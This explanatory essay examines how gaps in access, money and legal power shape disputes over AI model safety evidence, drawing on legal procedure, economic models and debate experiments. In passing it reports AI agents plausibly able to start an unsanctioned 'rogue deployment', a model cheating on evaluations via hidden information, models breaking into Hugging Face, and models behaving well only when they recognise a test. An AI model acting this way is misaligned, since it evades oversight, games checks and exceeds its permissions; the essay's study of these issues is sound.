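# How unequal resources shape disputes over AI model safety evidence

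## The parties, the proceedings and the evidence in dispute

Disputes over the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) model concern what the model can do, how it behaves in use, and whether its developer, the company that trains it, has the risks under control. Models such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are large programs that learn from vast amounts of data. The developer holds most of the evidence about its model. The other party may be a regulator, a legislature, a person who says the model harmed them, or an outside reviewer, meaning a person or organization not employed by the developer that tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims.

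These parties seldom have the same access to the model, or the same data, computing power, expertise, money, time or legal power. Any such difference is a resource gap. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, reviewed lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that such gaps, which they trace to seven sources, often determine whether a claim can go forward. A claimant with a valid claim may still have to settle because the facts needed to prove it are in a proprietary model or a company's logs.

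The developer is usually the stronger party on technical evidence, but it can still have less power than the other side. In June 2026, for example, the US government held back models from two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, while it had no settled standard for what makes a model safe to release.

### How a proceeding finds facts

In the adversarial model, which US and English courts use, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral judge or jury decides between them. The judge or jury sees the evidence that the parties could find and afford to present.

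Under the inquisitorial model, the decision-maker, or an official working for it, leads the gathering of evidence. French criminal courts follow this tradition, and a regulator's investigation works in much the same way, since one body asks the questions and then rules on the answers.

Disclosure means giving evidence to the other side. US courts call the pretrial process discovery. The requesting party asks for the evidence and the producing party holds it.

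The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. If a user must prove that a chatbot's replies caused an injury, and the conversation logs no longer exist, the user loses. If the developer had to prove that its product was safe, the missing logs would count against the developer instead.

### Five settings

In a lawsuit, a claimant sues the developer or a business that used the model. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, a job applicant challenges hiring software, and *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns an insurer's use of an algorithm in decisions about care. A judge decides what each side must hand over and which evidence is admissible, and a judge or jury then decides the facts, though many of these cases end before trial. Courts can compel access to documents, data, logs and even source code, but the claimant first has to show a need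 for it. If a business bought the model from someone else, the developer may not be a party to the case, and Cen and colleagues point out that the law then protects the developer more strongly against compelled access.

In agency investigations, an official body asks the questions. The main example is the European Commission's AI Office. On 2 August 2026, it began enforcing the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

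The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One batch covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and that the office may evaluate the model itself if the answers fall short. Outsiders can contribute to the process but do not control it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

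The US government also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by November 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center tests under agreements with developers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

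A government that fears immediate harm may issue an order without investigating first. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 publicly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim supported the government's decision to act but criticised the lack of any defined standard or benchmark. Government testers seem to have examined the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that their evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

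Officials decide first in this setting, and a developer that objects can ask a court to set the order aside. The court considers whether the government had adequate legal and factual grounds, which is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. The standard of review determines how closely the court examines those grounds. US judges normally work from the record the agency had when it decided, so the developer may get to see that record, though national security claims can keep parts of it secret.

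Legislative hearings produce testimony and sometimes a law, but no ruling on who is right. Legislators choose the witnesses and ask the questions. Committees of the US Congress can subpoena people and papers, although most witnesses come by invitation. Local bodies such as the New York City Council also hold hearings. At a House science committee hearing in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte asked the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, whether the US testing centre had enough resources. That week OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte cited the attack and Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more. An exchange like this can affect a budget but cannot test a technical claim,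 because nobody in the room has the model or the logs.

Outside reviews of a developer's claims depend on the developer's consent, since the reviewer has no power to compel anything. The two agree the terms, the reviewer forms a judgement, and investors, regulators or the public decide how to respond to it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe access through one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public and under which the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

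Access under such contracts varies a lot. For one assessment, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report under much worse conditions. The law scholar Kevin Frazier said in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI itself.

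### What each kind of evidence can show

The four-company assessment shows how much evidence a single safety claim can need. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. These conclusions required evidence about what the models could do, what they tended to do, and how well the companies watched them.

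Capability tests measure what a model can do. METR's best-known test measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors and researchers obsessively studying the resulting chart. Success on such a test is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have succeeded with a better set-up.

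Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats when it can. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. One clear case is enough to show that the behaviour occurs, but no number of clean runs can rule it out in untested situations.

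Usage logs record what people typed and what the model answered. They may be the only direct evidence an injured person has of what happened, but they provide little evidence about harms that have not happened yet. They also contain other people's private conversations, which gives developers a serious reason to resist handing them over, though one that suits their own interests. In some cases the logs may have been deleted. In the copyright suit that the *New York Times* brought against Microsoft and OpenAI, the parties have fought over which logs OpenAI had to keep.

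Internal documents can show what a developer knew and when. They can also show whether it softened or withheld bad test results, which public information rarely discloses, according to Brundage and colleagues. They are weaker evidence of how the model behaves. Cen and colleagues argue that a written method fits many possible systems. The harmful detail may be a threshold or a data-processing choice missing from the description.

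Incident records prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory. They can't show how often it happens without a count of all the times nothing went wrong, and their account of the failure itself can be incomplete. Frazier said that even after the 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack, it was unclear how far the intrusion had reached into OpenAI's own systems.

Judges and legislators who cannot read a test log depend on expert opinion to explain how the other evidence fits together. The quality of that opinion is limited by the material the expert saw. It also reflects the interests of whoever pays for it, which matters because a large share of the people who know a system best work for its developer.

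### Why a test result is open to dispute

Two honest laboratories can test a model of the same name and report opposite results because they used different prompts or tools. A model that fails a hacking test when it can only write text may pass when it can also run code and retry. IFP, a Washington policy institute, notes that finding a model's highest abilities takes experimentation with the software around it. Evaluators then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved the problem, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty.

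The laboratories may not have had the same model either. Developers update and retire models, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Safeguards also differ. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US centre, has explained that developers often give the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what the underlying model could do, but it also lets a developer reply, correctly, that the public product would have refused.

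Chance also affects test results, because the same input can produce different outputs. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, a tester who makes 100 independent runs still has a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing nothing wrong. At 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Those extra runs are expensive when an agent works for hours on each task.

The way a test is scored can also be disputed. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking will pass the agent even if it made a huge mistake along the way.

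The hardest objection to answer is that the model may have recognised the test. If cues in the prompt or the surroundings distinguish a test from ordinary use, a model can behave well when tested and badly otherwise, so a good score is weak evidence of its ordinary behaviour. A tester can make the test more realistic, which requires data about real use. A tester can also examine the model's internal workings (white-box access) as well as its inputs and outputs (black-box access), but white-box access requires the developer's permission or a court order.

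A party can answer many of these objections by rerunning the test under the conditions its opponent prefers, but if it lacks the money or access to do so, it has to defend its only result.

### Staff and money

The main public testing bodies are small. The EU office had 145 staff in July 2026, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a proposal for 38 more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before and after release, has £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for it in October. METR's tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, gives its spending in 2024, before its recent growth.

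| Body | Staff | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 in July 2026, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance | – | Soares |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (undated) | £66m a year (undated); £120m more announced in October 2026 | AI Security Institute; HM Treasury |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Less than a third of the UK institute's (2026) | $10m for fiscal 2026, or about $15m with a loan | Transformer; IFP |
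| METR | About 35 (2026) | $8.2m spent in 2024; about $71m in commitments over six months (2026) | ProPublica; Business Standard |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | – | Up to £200m in model credits for one UK biosecurity laboratory (October 2026) | HM Treasury |

The developers' row indicates only scale. It shows that two companies could offer a single laboratory credits worth three times the UK institute's yearly funding. The companies set the price of those credits themselves, so the cost to them is probably lower. The row leaves out the developers' revenue and their spending on testing, lawyers and experts, which would be the better comparison.

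The UK institute's annual funding figure also excludes its priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The rows overlap, since METR receives donations from the UK institute and the EU office pays it for technical advice. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of their free computing credits.

Public bodies with more staff and money do not necessarily have more legal power. The EU office can fine a developer, while the better-funded UK institute has no direct regulatory powers. Money is also not always enough to recruit experts. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent rather than funds, even with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Kratsios made a similar point to Congress about government recruitment, saying that the people who can test these models can easily earn more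 in the private sector.

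## How adversarial fact-finding works and what unequal spending does to it

A judge in an adversarial proceeding depends on the parties for evidence, and economists have formally modeled when this should bring out the truth. Their results are fairly encouraging when each side can find and afford the evidence that helps it, but much less so when one side can't.

Every legal system mixes adversarial and inquisitorial procedure, according to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), whose *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* applies the two models to how communities on the chat platform Discord handle complaints. They add that, in earlier research, people tended to regard adversarial procedure as fairer, while inquisitorial procedure was more strongly directed at finding the truth. Several of the economists discussed below dispute the point about truth.

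### Why rivals can bring out the truth

Suppose a developer with no opponent knows how often its model gives dangerous instructions and can prove the figure if it wants to. The figure might be 1, 5 or 20 percent. A regulator who knows that the developer has this figure can assume it is 20 percent if the developer doesn't disclose it. A developer with a rate of 1 or 5 percent will then disclose it, because either looks better than 20. Only a developer with a 20 percent rate has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the regulator's assumption about a silent developer is correct.

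*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between parties may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is shrewd enough to be suspicious of silence and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want. A regulator who doesn't know that a relevant figure exists, or who takes silence for innocence, will let the worst developer through. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them reduces or even removes the decision-maker's need for shrewdness and prior knowledge. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) gives the intuition that evidence that hurts one party helps the other, so one of them will produce it.

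Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition more exactly. The whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party both wants it known and can show it. Disputes over model safety often fail this condition even though the parties are bitterly opposed. An injured user who wants the court to see the 20 percent figure doesn't have it, and the developer would rather not disclose it. The parties' interests can also be less opposed than they look. A business sued over a model it bought may have as much to hide as the developer, and an outside reviewer who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of this one.

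The argument also requires evidence that a party can hide but can't fake. Vaccari (2023) points out that in many situations people can misreport at a reasonable cost. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, model this case with a plaintiff and a defendant who both know the true damages. Testifying costs each of them a fixed amount, plus an amount that grows with the square of the exaggeration, on the reasoning that experts charge more the further they stretch the truth.

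Suppose the judge expects damages of 10 and the fixed cost of testifying is 2. If the true figure lies between 8 and 12, neither party testifies and the judge awards 10, which may be wrong by as much as 2. If the true figure is 15, the plaintiff testifies and claims almost 16, and the judge corrects for the exaggeration and awards 15. In this model, lying wastes money but does not mislead the judge. Errors arise when testifying would cost a party more than it would gain. Emons and Fluet give both sides the same costs, but a party that had to pay more to testify would presumably stay silent over a wider range of true figures, and a judge who didn't know why would misinterpret the silence.

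They also compared this procedure with an inquisitorial one, in which the judge decides how many parties to hear. The inquisitorial procedure did better when the judge cared very little about errors, because she could skip the testimony, and when she cared a great deal, because she could order it. The adversarial procedure could do better when she cared moderately, for example if testimony was expensive. The harm from a wrong answer about catastrophic risk far outweighs the expense of a hearing, so for such questions their result favours an official who can summon witnesses.

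### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, observe that most of the later literature does the same, although gathering information is costly in practice. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask instead who will gather the information.

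Their argument runs roughly as follows. There may be evidence that a model is dangerous and separate evidence that it is safe, and each kind takes effort to find. If investigators find neither kind or both, the government keeps a default policy, such as release with restrictions. Strong evidence of only one kind leads it to ban the model or allow unrestricted release. The government can't see how hard an investigator works, so it can only tie her reward to the decision.

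If a single neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision departs from the default, she has a reason to stop after her first finding, because evidence for the other side would cancel it and cost her the bonus. If she earns the bonus when the decision stays at the default, she can collect it by doing nothing. Using two advocates avoids both problems. Each is rewarded when the decision favors their side, so each keeps searching even though their findings may cancel out.

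Kartik and colleagues note that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit in advance to payments that depend on the outcome. A developer with a product launch at stake or a claimant seeking damages needs no such promise. But a salaried official or a nonprofit reviewer gains little personally from either result, so the argument applies less to them.

Two opposing advocates do not always both search for evidence. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, assumed that both parties could reach the same source of evidence, and in that model only one of them searches. When Kim (2015) gave each side its own expert, both could find searching worthwhile, depending on the cost. Kim also found that the parties will pay for advice that a judge would think too expensive, but that the same amount of advice leads to a more accurate decision when the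 judge commissions it from a court-appointed expert.

In an early psychology experiment, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had participants buy facts about a fictional assault case, some as partisan lawyers and some as neutral investigators. Partisans whose first facts went against their client searched harder than the neutral investigators did. This is the diligence Dewatripont and Tirole would later predict, but it made the evidence presented to the decision-maker look more evenly balanced than the facts were.

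In an experiment, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial questioning uncovered a fact that one party wanted to hide. Inquisitorial questioning worked better when the opponent had no inkling of the fact, but adversarial questioning worked better when the opponent had a clue. An injured user seldom has any clue to what a developer's internal tests found, so this result favours an investigation by a regulator. A leaked memo or a candid published risk report could give the user that clue and make adversarial questioning more effective.

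### What silence tells a judge

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared a procedure in which the arbitrator investigates alone with one in which two opposing parties report to her. The adversarial procedure was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties. Its advantage came from the burden of proof. If neither party produces conclusive evidence, the arbitrator can still learn something from that and rule against the party that was more likely to know.

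Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each side has a 50 percent chance of holding proof of the truth, which it shows only if the proof helps its case. If neither side shows proof, the judge rules against the developer. She is wrong only if the model is safe and the developer had no proof, which happens 25 percent of the time. A neutral investigator with the same 50 percent chance of finding proof does no better.

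Suppose instead that the developer has a 90 percent chance of holding proof and the challenger, the side that says the model is unsafe, has only a 10 percent chance. The average is the same, but the judge's error rate falls to 5 percent if she rules against a silent developer, because silence from a developer that almost certainly knows the answer is strong evidence that the model is unsafe. If she gives the silent developer the benefit of the doubt, she is wrong 45 percent of the time. An earlier version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* describes the underlying property as increasing returns to improving an interested party's information. Unequal knowledge therefore need not harm accuracy, but it does great harm when the judge draws the wrong conclusion from it.

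Evidence about AI models is rarely conclusive, which weakens the inference. Kim worked out by how much. Let e be the chance that a party's expert finds any evidence and p the chance that this evidence points the right way. If a judge starts at even odds and believes that only the developer consulted an expert, the developer's silence should raise her belief that the model is unsafe to

(ep + 1 − e) / [(ep + 1 − e) + (e(1 − p) + 1 − e)]

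A developer with an unsafe model stays silent if its expert found the damaging evidence or found nothing, and the top line covers both cases. If e and p are both 0.9, the developer's silence raises the judge's belief that the model is unsafe from 50 to 83 percent. If e is only 0.3, the belief rises to just 57 percent, since the developer probably has nothing to show either way. If both sides are silent and the judge believes they consulted equally good experts, the belief stays at 50 percent.

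A regulator therefore has to know which tests a developer ran, or could easily have run, before she can infer much from missing results. She also has to allow for innocent reasons for withholding them. In these theoretical models, disclosing evidence costs nothing once a party has found it. In practice, disclosure may expose users' conversations, trade secrets or instructions for misuse, so a developer with a safe model might still prefer to withhold its evidence.

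### When one side spends more

Up to this point a party has either had the evidence or not. Most litigation is messier, because both sides have something to say and money helps them to say more of it. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, treated a lawsuit as a contest in which success depends on the true degree of fault and on the effort each side invests. In the simplest version, θ (theta) is the true strength of the challenger's case on a scale from 0 to 1, x is what the challenger spends and y is what the developer spends. The challenger's chance of winning is

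P = θx / (θx + (1 − θ)y)

If both sides spend the same amount, the spending terms cancel and P, the challenger's probability of winning, equals θ, the strength of its case. A challenger with a case of strength 0.7 therefore wins 70 percent of the time. If the developer spends ten times as much as the challenger, P falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 10), or about 19 percent.

Under the formula, the challenger's odds of winning are the odds on the merits, θ/(1 − θ), multiplied by the ratio of its spending to the developer's, x/y. For a case of strength 0.7, the odds on the merits are 2.33 to 1, so the challenger's chance of winning falls below even once the developer spends more than 2.33 times as much. For a case of strength 0.9, the developer would have to spend more than 9 times as much.

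| Strength of the challenger's case (θ) | Equal spending | Outspent 2 to 1 | Outspent 5 to 1 | Outspent 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 54% | 32% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 64% | 47% |

De Mot and Miceli (2014), in *Comparing All-Or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages*, derived the formula from a model of how a court weighs evidence. The evidence against the defendant is the true strength of the case times the plaintiff's effort, θx. The evidence for the defendant is (1 − θ)y. The court uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to combine the two with its initial leaning. It finds for the plaintiff if liability then seems more likely than not. The parties don't know which way the court leans and treat every leaning from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the leaning is high enough for the plaintiff to win is then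 exactly P.

This court correctly weighs the evidence it receives but never corrects for how much each side could afford to produce. A judge who knew that one side had outspent the other ten to one could undo the effect by discounting that side's evidence accordingly, much as the judge in Emons and Fluet's model undoes the exaggeration. She would need to know both budgets and that the extra money bought more evidence rather than better evidence.

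### What sets the spending

In De Mot and Miceli's model, each side adds effort until the cost of the last unit equals the expected gain from it. When both sides have the same sum at stake, they spend the same amount of money, but if a unit of evidence costs the challenger ten times as much as it costs the developer, the developer ends up with ten times as much evidence.

A challenger brings a $1 million claim with a strength of 0.7. If both sides have the same unit costs, each spends $210,000 and the challenger wins 70 percent of the time, so the lawsuit is worth $490,000 to the challenger after costs. If the challenger's unit costs are ten times the other side's, each side spends about $153,000 and the challenger wins 19 percent of the time. The lawsuit is then worth about $36,000, and few lawyers would take it even though the claim is just as true.

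In AI cases, the developer's unit costs are likely to be much lower than the challenger's. A developer can have the people who built its logging system search the logs, while a challenger must first win access to them and then pay an expert to learn what the developer's staff already know. Computing power adds to the difference, since a developer runs its own model at cost and everyone else pays the list price or asks for free credits.

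Stakes matter just as much, since the same reasoning implies that a party with ten times as much to lose will spend ten times as much. A user may be suing over one injury while the developer worries about the thousand claims that could follow a defeat. The reverse can happen when a small firm faces a regulator that wants to set an example.

The amount spent on a contest is a poor guide to whether it is fair. In this model, both sides spend most when the outcome is most uncertain and less once one of them is clearly losing. De Mot and Miceli note, citing earlier work, that the favourite reduces its effort when the underdog does. Low spending on a case may therefore mean that the challenger couldn't afford to fight it.

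*Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, found a pattern that is worse for the weaker party. In its model, two adversaries can each pay for public information about an unknown fact, and each hopes to stop when the information favours its side. When information becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary collects less and the other collects more. In a laboratory test, participants behaved much as predicted, buying more when their own cost was low and when their opponent's cost was high. They made mistakes in 15 percent of decisions. They bought in 39 percent of the cases where they should have stopped, and stopped in 8 percent of the cases where they should have bought. They showed little sign of learning over 40 rounds.

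The stronger party makes less effort in one model and more in the other, probably because the evidence arrives differently. In the laboratory, each piece of evidence was public and the parties could respond to it, as with a series of published test results. In the lawsuit model, each side chooses its total effort once. Disputes over AI model safety contain some of both, so it is hard to generalize about how a developer will respond when an opponent runs short of money. Neither model includes a hard limit on a party's budget, but a nonprofit or public agency with a fixed annual grant can't spend more just because a case warrants it.

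The remedy also affects spending. De Mot and Miceli compared the usual rule, under which a defendant pays full damages if liability is more likely than not, with a rule under which it pays in proportion to the probability of liability. When both sides had the same unit costs, the usual rule led to more spending except in very weak and very strong cases, because more depended on winning. But it also matched payment to conduct better, since careless defendants paid more on average than under the proportionate rule and careful ones paid less. A regulator choosing between a ban and graded restrictions may face a similar tradeoff. Graded restrictions lower the stakes and reduce spending on the dispute, but they are likely to burden some developers that did nothing wrong.

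Legal power can give a government advantages that a developer can't always offset by spending more. *Argumentation Quantity and Quality* (Osório and Luppi, 2019) gives a general form of the contest formula that includes a multiplier for bias towards one side. A court that defers to the government on national security can be treated as having such a bias. Suppose a developer challenges a government order with a case of strength 0.7, and the court's deference cuts its odds to a quarter of what they would otherwise be. The developer then wins 37 percent of the time at equal spending, and needs to outspend the government by about 1.7 to 1 for an even chance. A rich developer could in theory spend that much, but no amount of spending would let it see evidence that the government may lawfully keep secret.

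### Can money stand in for truth?

The 19 percent figure rests on the questionable assumption that spending can overcome any weakness in a case. In the formula, as long as θ is below 1, a developer that spends enough can push the challenger's chances as close to zero as it likes, however clearly the facts favor the challenger.

One way to relax this is to raise both spending amounts to a power that measures how much effort matters. Osório and Luppi attribute this version to Hirshleifer and Osborne. At a power of 1, the challenger with a 0.7 case who is outspent ten to one wins 19 percent of the time, as before. At a power of one half the figure is 42 percent, and at a power of 2 it is 2 percent. Hirshleifer and Osborne concluded that whether success matches true fault depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. Somebody would have to measure that for the particular kind of court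 and evidence.

Osório and Luppi go further and cap what money can do. They argue that even unlimited effort may not guarantee a win, because an opponent can exploit the weak parts of an argument. In their formula a is the sound fraction of the challenger's arguments and b the sound fraction of the developer's, both above one half. The challenger's chance is

P = (ax + (1 − b)y) / (x + y)

In the second formula, each side's effort helps it, except for the unsound part, which helps the opponent. With a at 0.95 and b at 0.55, the challenger wins 70 percent of the time at equal spending, as with the first formula. Outspent ten to one, it still wins about 50 percent of the time, and its chance never falls below 45 percent however much the developer spends. Two reasonable formulas therefore give the same result at equal spending but differ by about 30 percentage points at ten to one. The first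 formula's 19 percent is a worked example and shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how real courts behave.

The cap is most plausible where an opponent can examine the arguments it faces. If a developer submits fifty flawed tests, a competent expert with access to them can point out fifty flaws. If the expert sees only a summary of the results, or has the budget to check only two tests, most of the flaws go undetected and the situation is closer to what the original formula describes.

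De Mot and Miceli also suggest that truthful evidence is usually cheaper to produce, because a real document costs less than a convincing forgery and honest witnesses find it easier to be consistent. A party with the facts on its side would then have lower unit costs, which would give it some protection against a richer opponent. If the challenger with a 0.7 case could produce evidence at half the developer's cost, it would win 82 percent of the time. This protection works well when both sides start with access to what happened, but badly when the evidence is in the developer's files, because a challenger who is right then has to pay more to get the true evidence than the developer pays to present a favourable selection of it.

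Selection is probably the more serious danger, since it requires no forgery. Kim quotes the law scholar Samuel Gross, who described in 1991 how a party can informally consult a dozen experts, retain the five most promising and name the one whose opinion helps most. US rules generally keep the opponent from learning about the others. Suppose a model is unsafe and each expert independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. A party that can afford only one expert has a 10 percent chance of getting a favourable report, while a party that can afford twelve has a 72 percent chance of getting at least one.

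Kim shows that two opposing expert reports of equal quality cancel out in court and leave the judge where she started, which is why critics speak of a "money contest". A party that benefits from doubt therefore needs only one report. A judge can discount a favourable report if she knows that a party searched among several experts to get it. If she starts from even odds, a favourable report from a single randomly chosen expert should raise her belief that the model is safe to 90 percent, but a favourable report picked from twelve should raise it only to 58 percent. The same arithmetic applies when a developer runs an evaluation in twelve configurations and publishes only the best result.

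### Parties that come back

A large organisation's advantage goes beyond the money it can spend on a single case. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into repeat players, who are in court often, and one-shotters, who are there once. A repeat player can anticipate litigation and keep its records accordingly. It has ready access to specialists and already knows the officials. It can also accept losing one case if its policy gives better results over many.

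The advantage Galanter considers most important is that a repeat player can litigate to shape the rules as well as to win the case at hand. It settles cases that might set a bad precedent and fights those it expects to win. A one-shotter with medical bills takes the settlement. Over time the law comes to favour repeat players, because they choose which cases set precedents.

An AI developer that settles the suits with the most damaging logs and takes the weak ones to trial will shape the public evidence about its models, because a settlement normally leaves no findings of fact. Anyone who later counted verdicts would overestimate how safe the models are.

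Researchers have questioned how large the advantage is. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) examined a century of decisions by sixteen US state supreme courts and found that stronger parties did better, but only modestly. It is hard to tell whether such figures support or undermine Galanter's argument because, as De Mot and Miceli note, the cases that reach trial tend to be the close ones. If a repeat player settles the rest cheaply, its advantage appears in the settlements, where outsiders can't see it.

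Governments, law firms and evaluators can be repeat players too. The government is in court more often than anyone, and law firms that represent many claimants learn from one case to the next. An evaluator that has tested models from four developers knows things about the industry that a lawyer with one client does not. A developer facing its first export-control order may be the one-shotter in that dispute.

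Consumer arbitration offers a cleaner measurement of one part of the argument. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru study disputes between investors and brokerage firms, in which both sides help choose the arbitrator. They report that the average firm had been through 81 cases, and that firms often keep private rankings of arbitrators. They estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise awards to consumers by $60,000 on average. About 40 percent of that effect arises because arbitrators compete to be chosen, which makes the whole pool more favourable to the industry, so even a well-informed consumer can't avoid it.

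The $60,000 is a statistical model's estimate of what would happen under a different system, so it is less certain than a direct comparison. But the mechanism is easy to recognise in outside reviews of AI models. A developer that picks its reviewers, and knows how earlier ones behaved, can influence the field without pressuring anyone. Egan and colleagues also found that giving the parties more choice would help informed consumers and hurt uninformed ones, which is a reason not to try to fix the problem by letting each side pick.

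### Judges who hear debates

AI researchers have run controlled experiments on adversarial procedure to learn how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. One proposal is to have two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea mainly with human debaters. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its undergraduate debate team. The debaters, but not the judge, read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. One debater defended the right answer to a hard question about it, and the other defended a wrong answer. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotations from the story. The judge gave a probability for each answer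 after every round and lost a few points for each extra round she requested. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert who had a 50 percent chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

Judges were right in 84 percent of the 154 human debates and 74 percent of the 96 human consultancies. In consultancies, a lone dishonest expert fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added the consultancy condition partway through, with a changing group of debaters. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, replaced the human experts, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78 percent) and consultancy (80 percent). GPT-4 argued poorly and was bad at lying, so that result is now mostly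 of historical interest.

In 46 percent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 25 percent, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. These categories can overlap. Honest debaters would probably miss important evidence more often if they had less time, weaker staff or half the documents, but the debaters here all had the full story and similar skill.

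Later experiments changed the gap in ability between debaters and judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concluded that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal in fields where one can check the answer. It cites earlier work on mathematics, coding and logic in which debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the reading experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reached the result in its title by having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate before human non-experts and before weaker models. An agency that is short of experts therefore has reason to be cautious about using a cheap AI model to judge the parties' arguments.

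Extra turns can partly make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for another. It compares three formats: an answer alone, an answer with a critic's reply, and an answer with a reply and a rebuttal. With a weakened judge, the three-step format worked best and the answer alone worked worst. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

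Theorists have reached a similar conclusion about trials. *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* finds that cross-examination tends to make decisions worse unless the side that called the witness can question the witness again. Those running a hearing on model safety can easily apply this lesson by giving a party whose test is attacked enough time and access to the model to respond, since a reviewer whose access has expired can't rerun anything.

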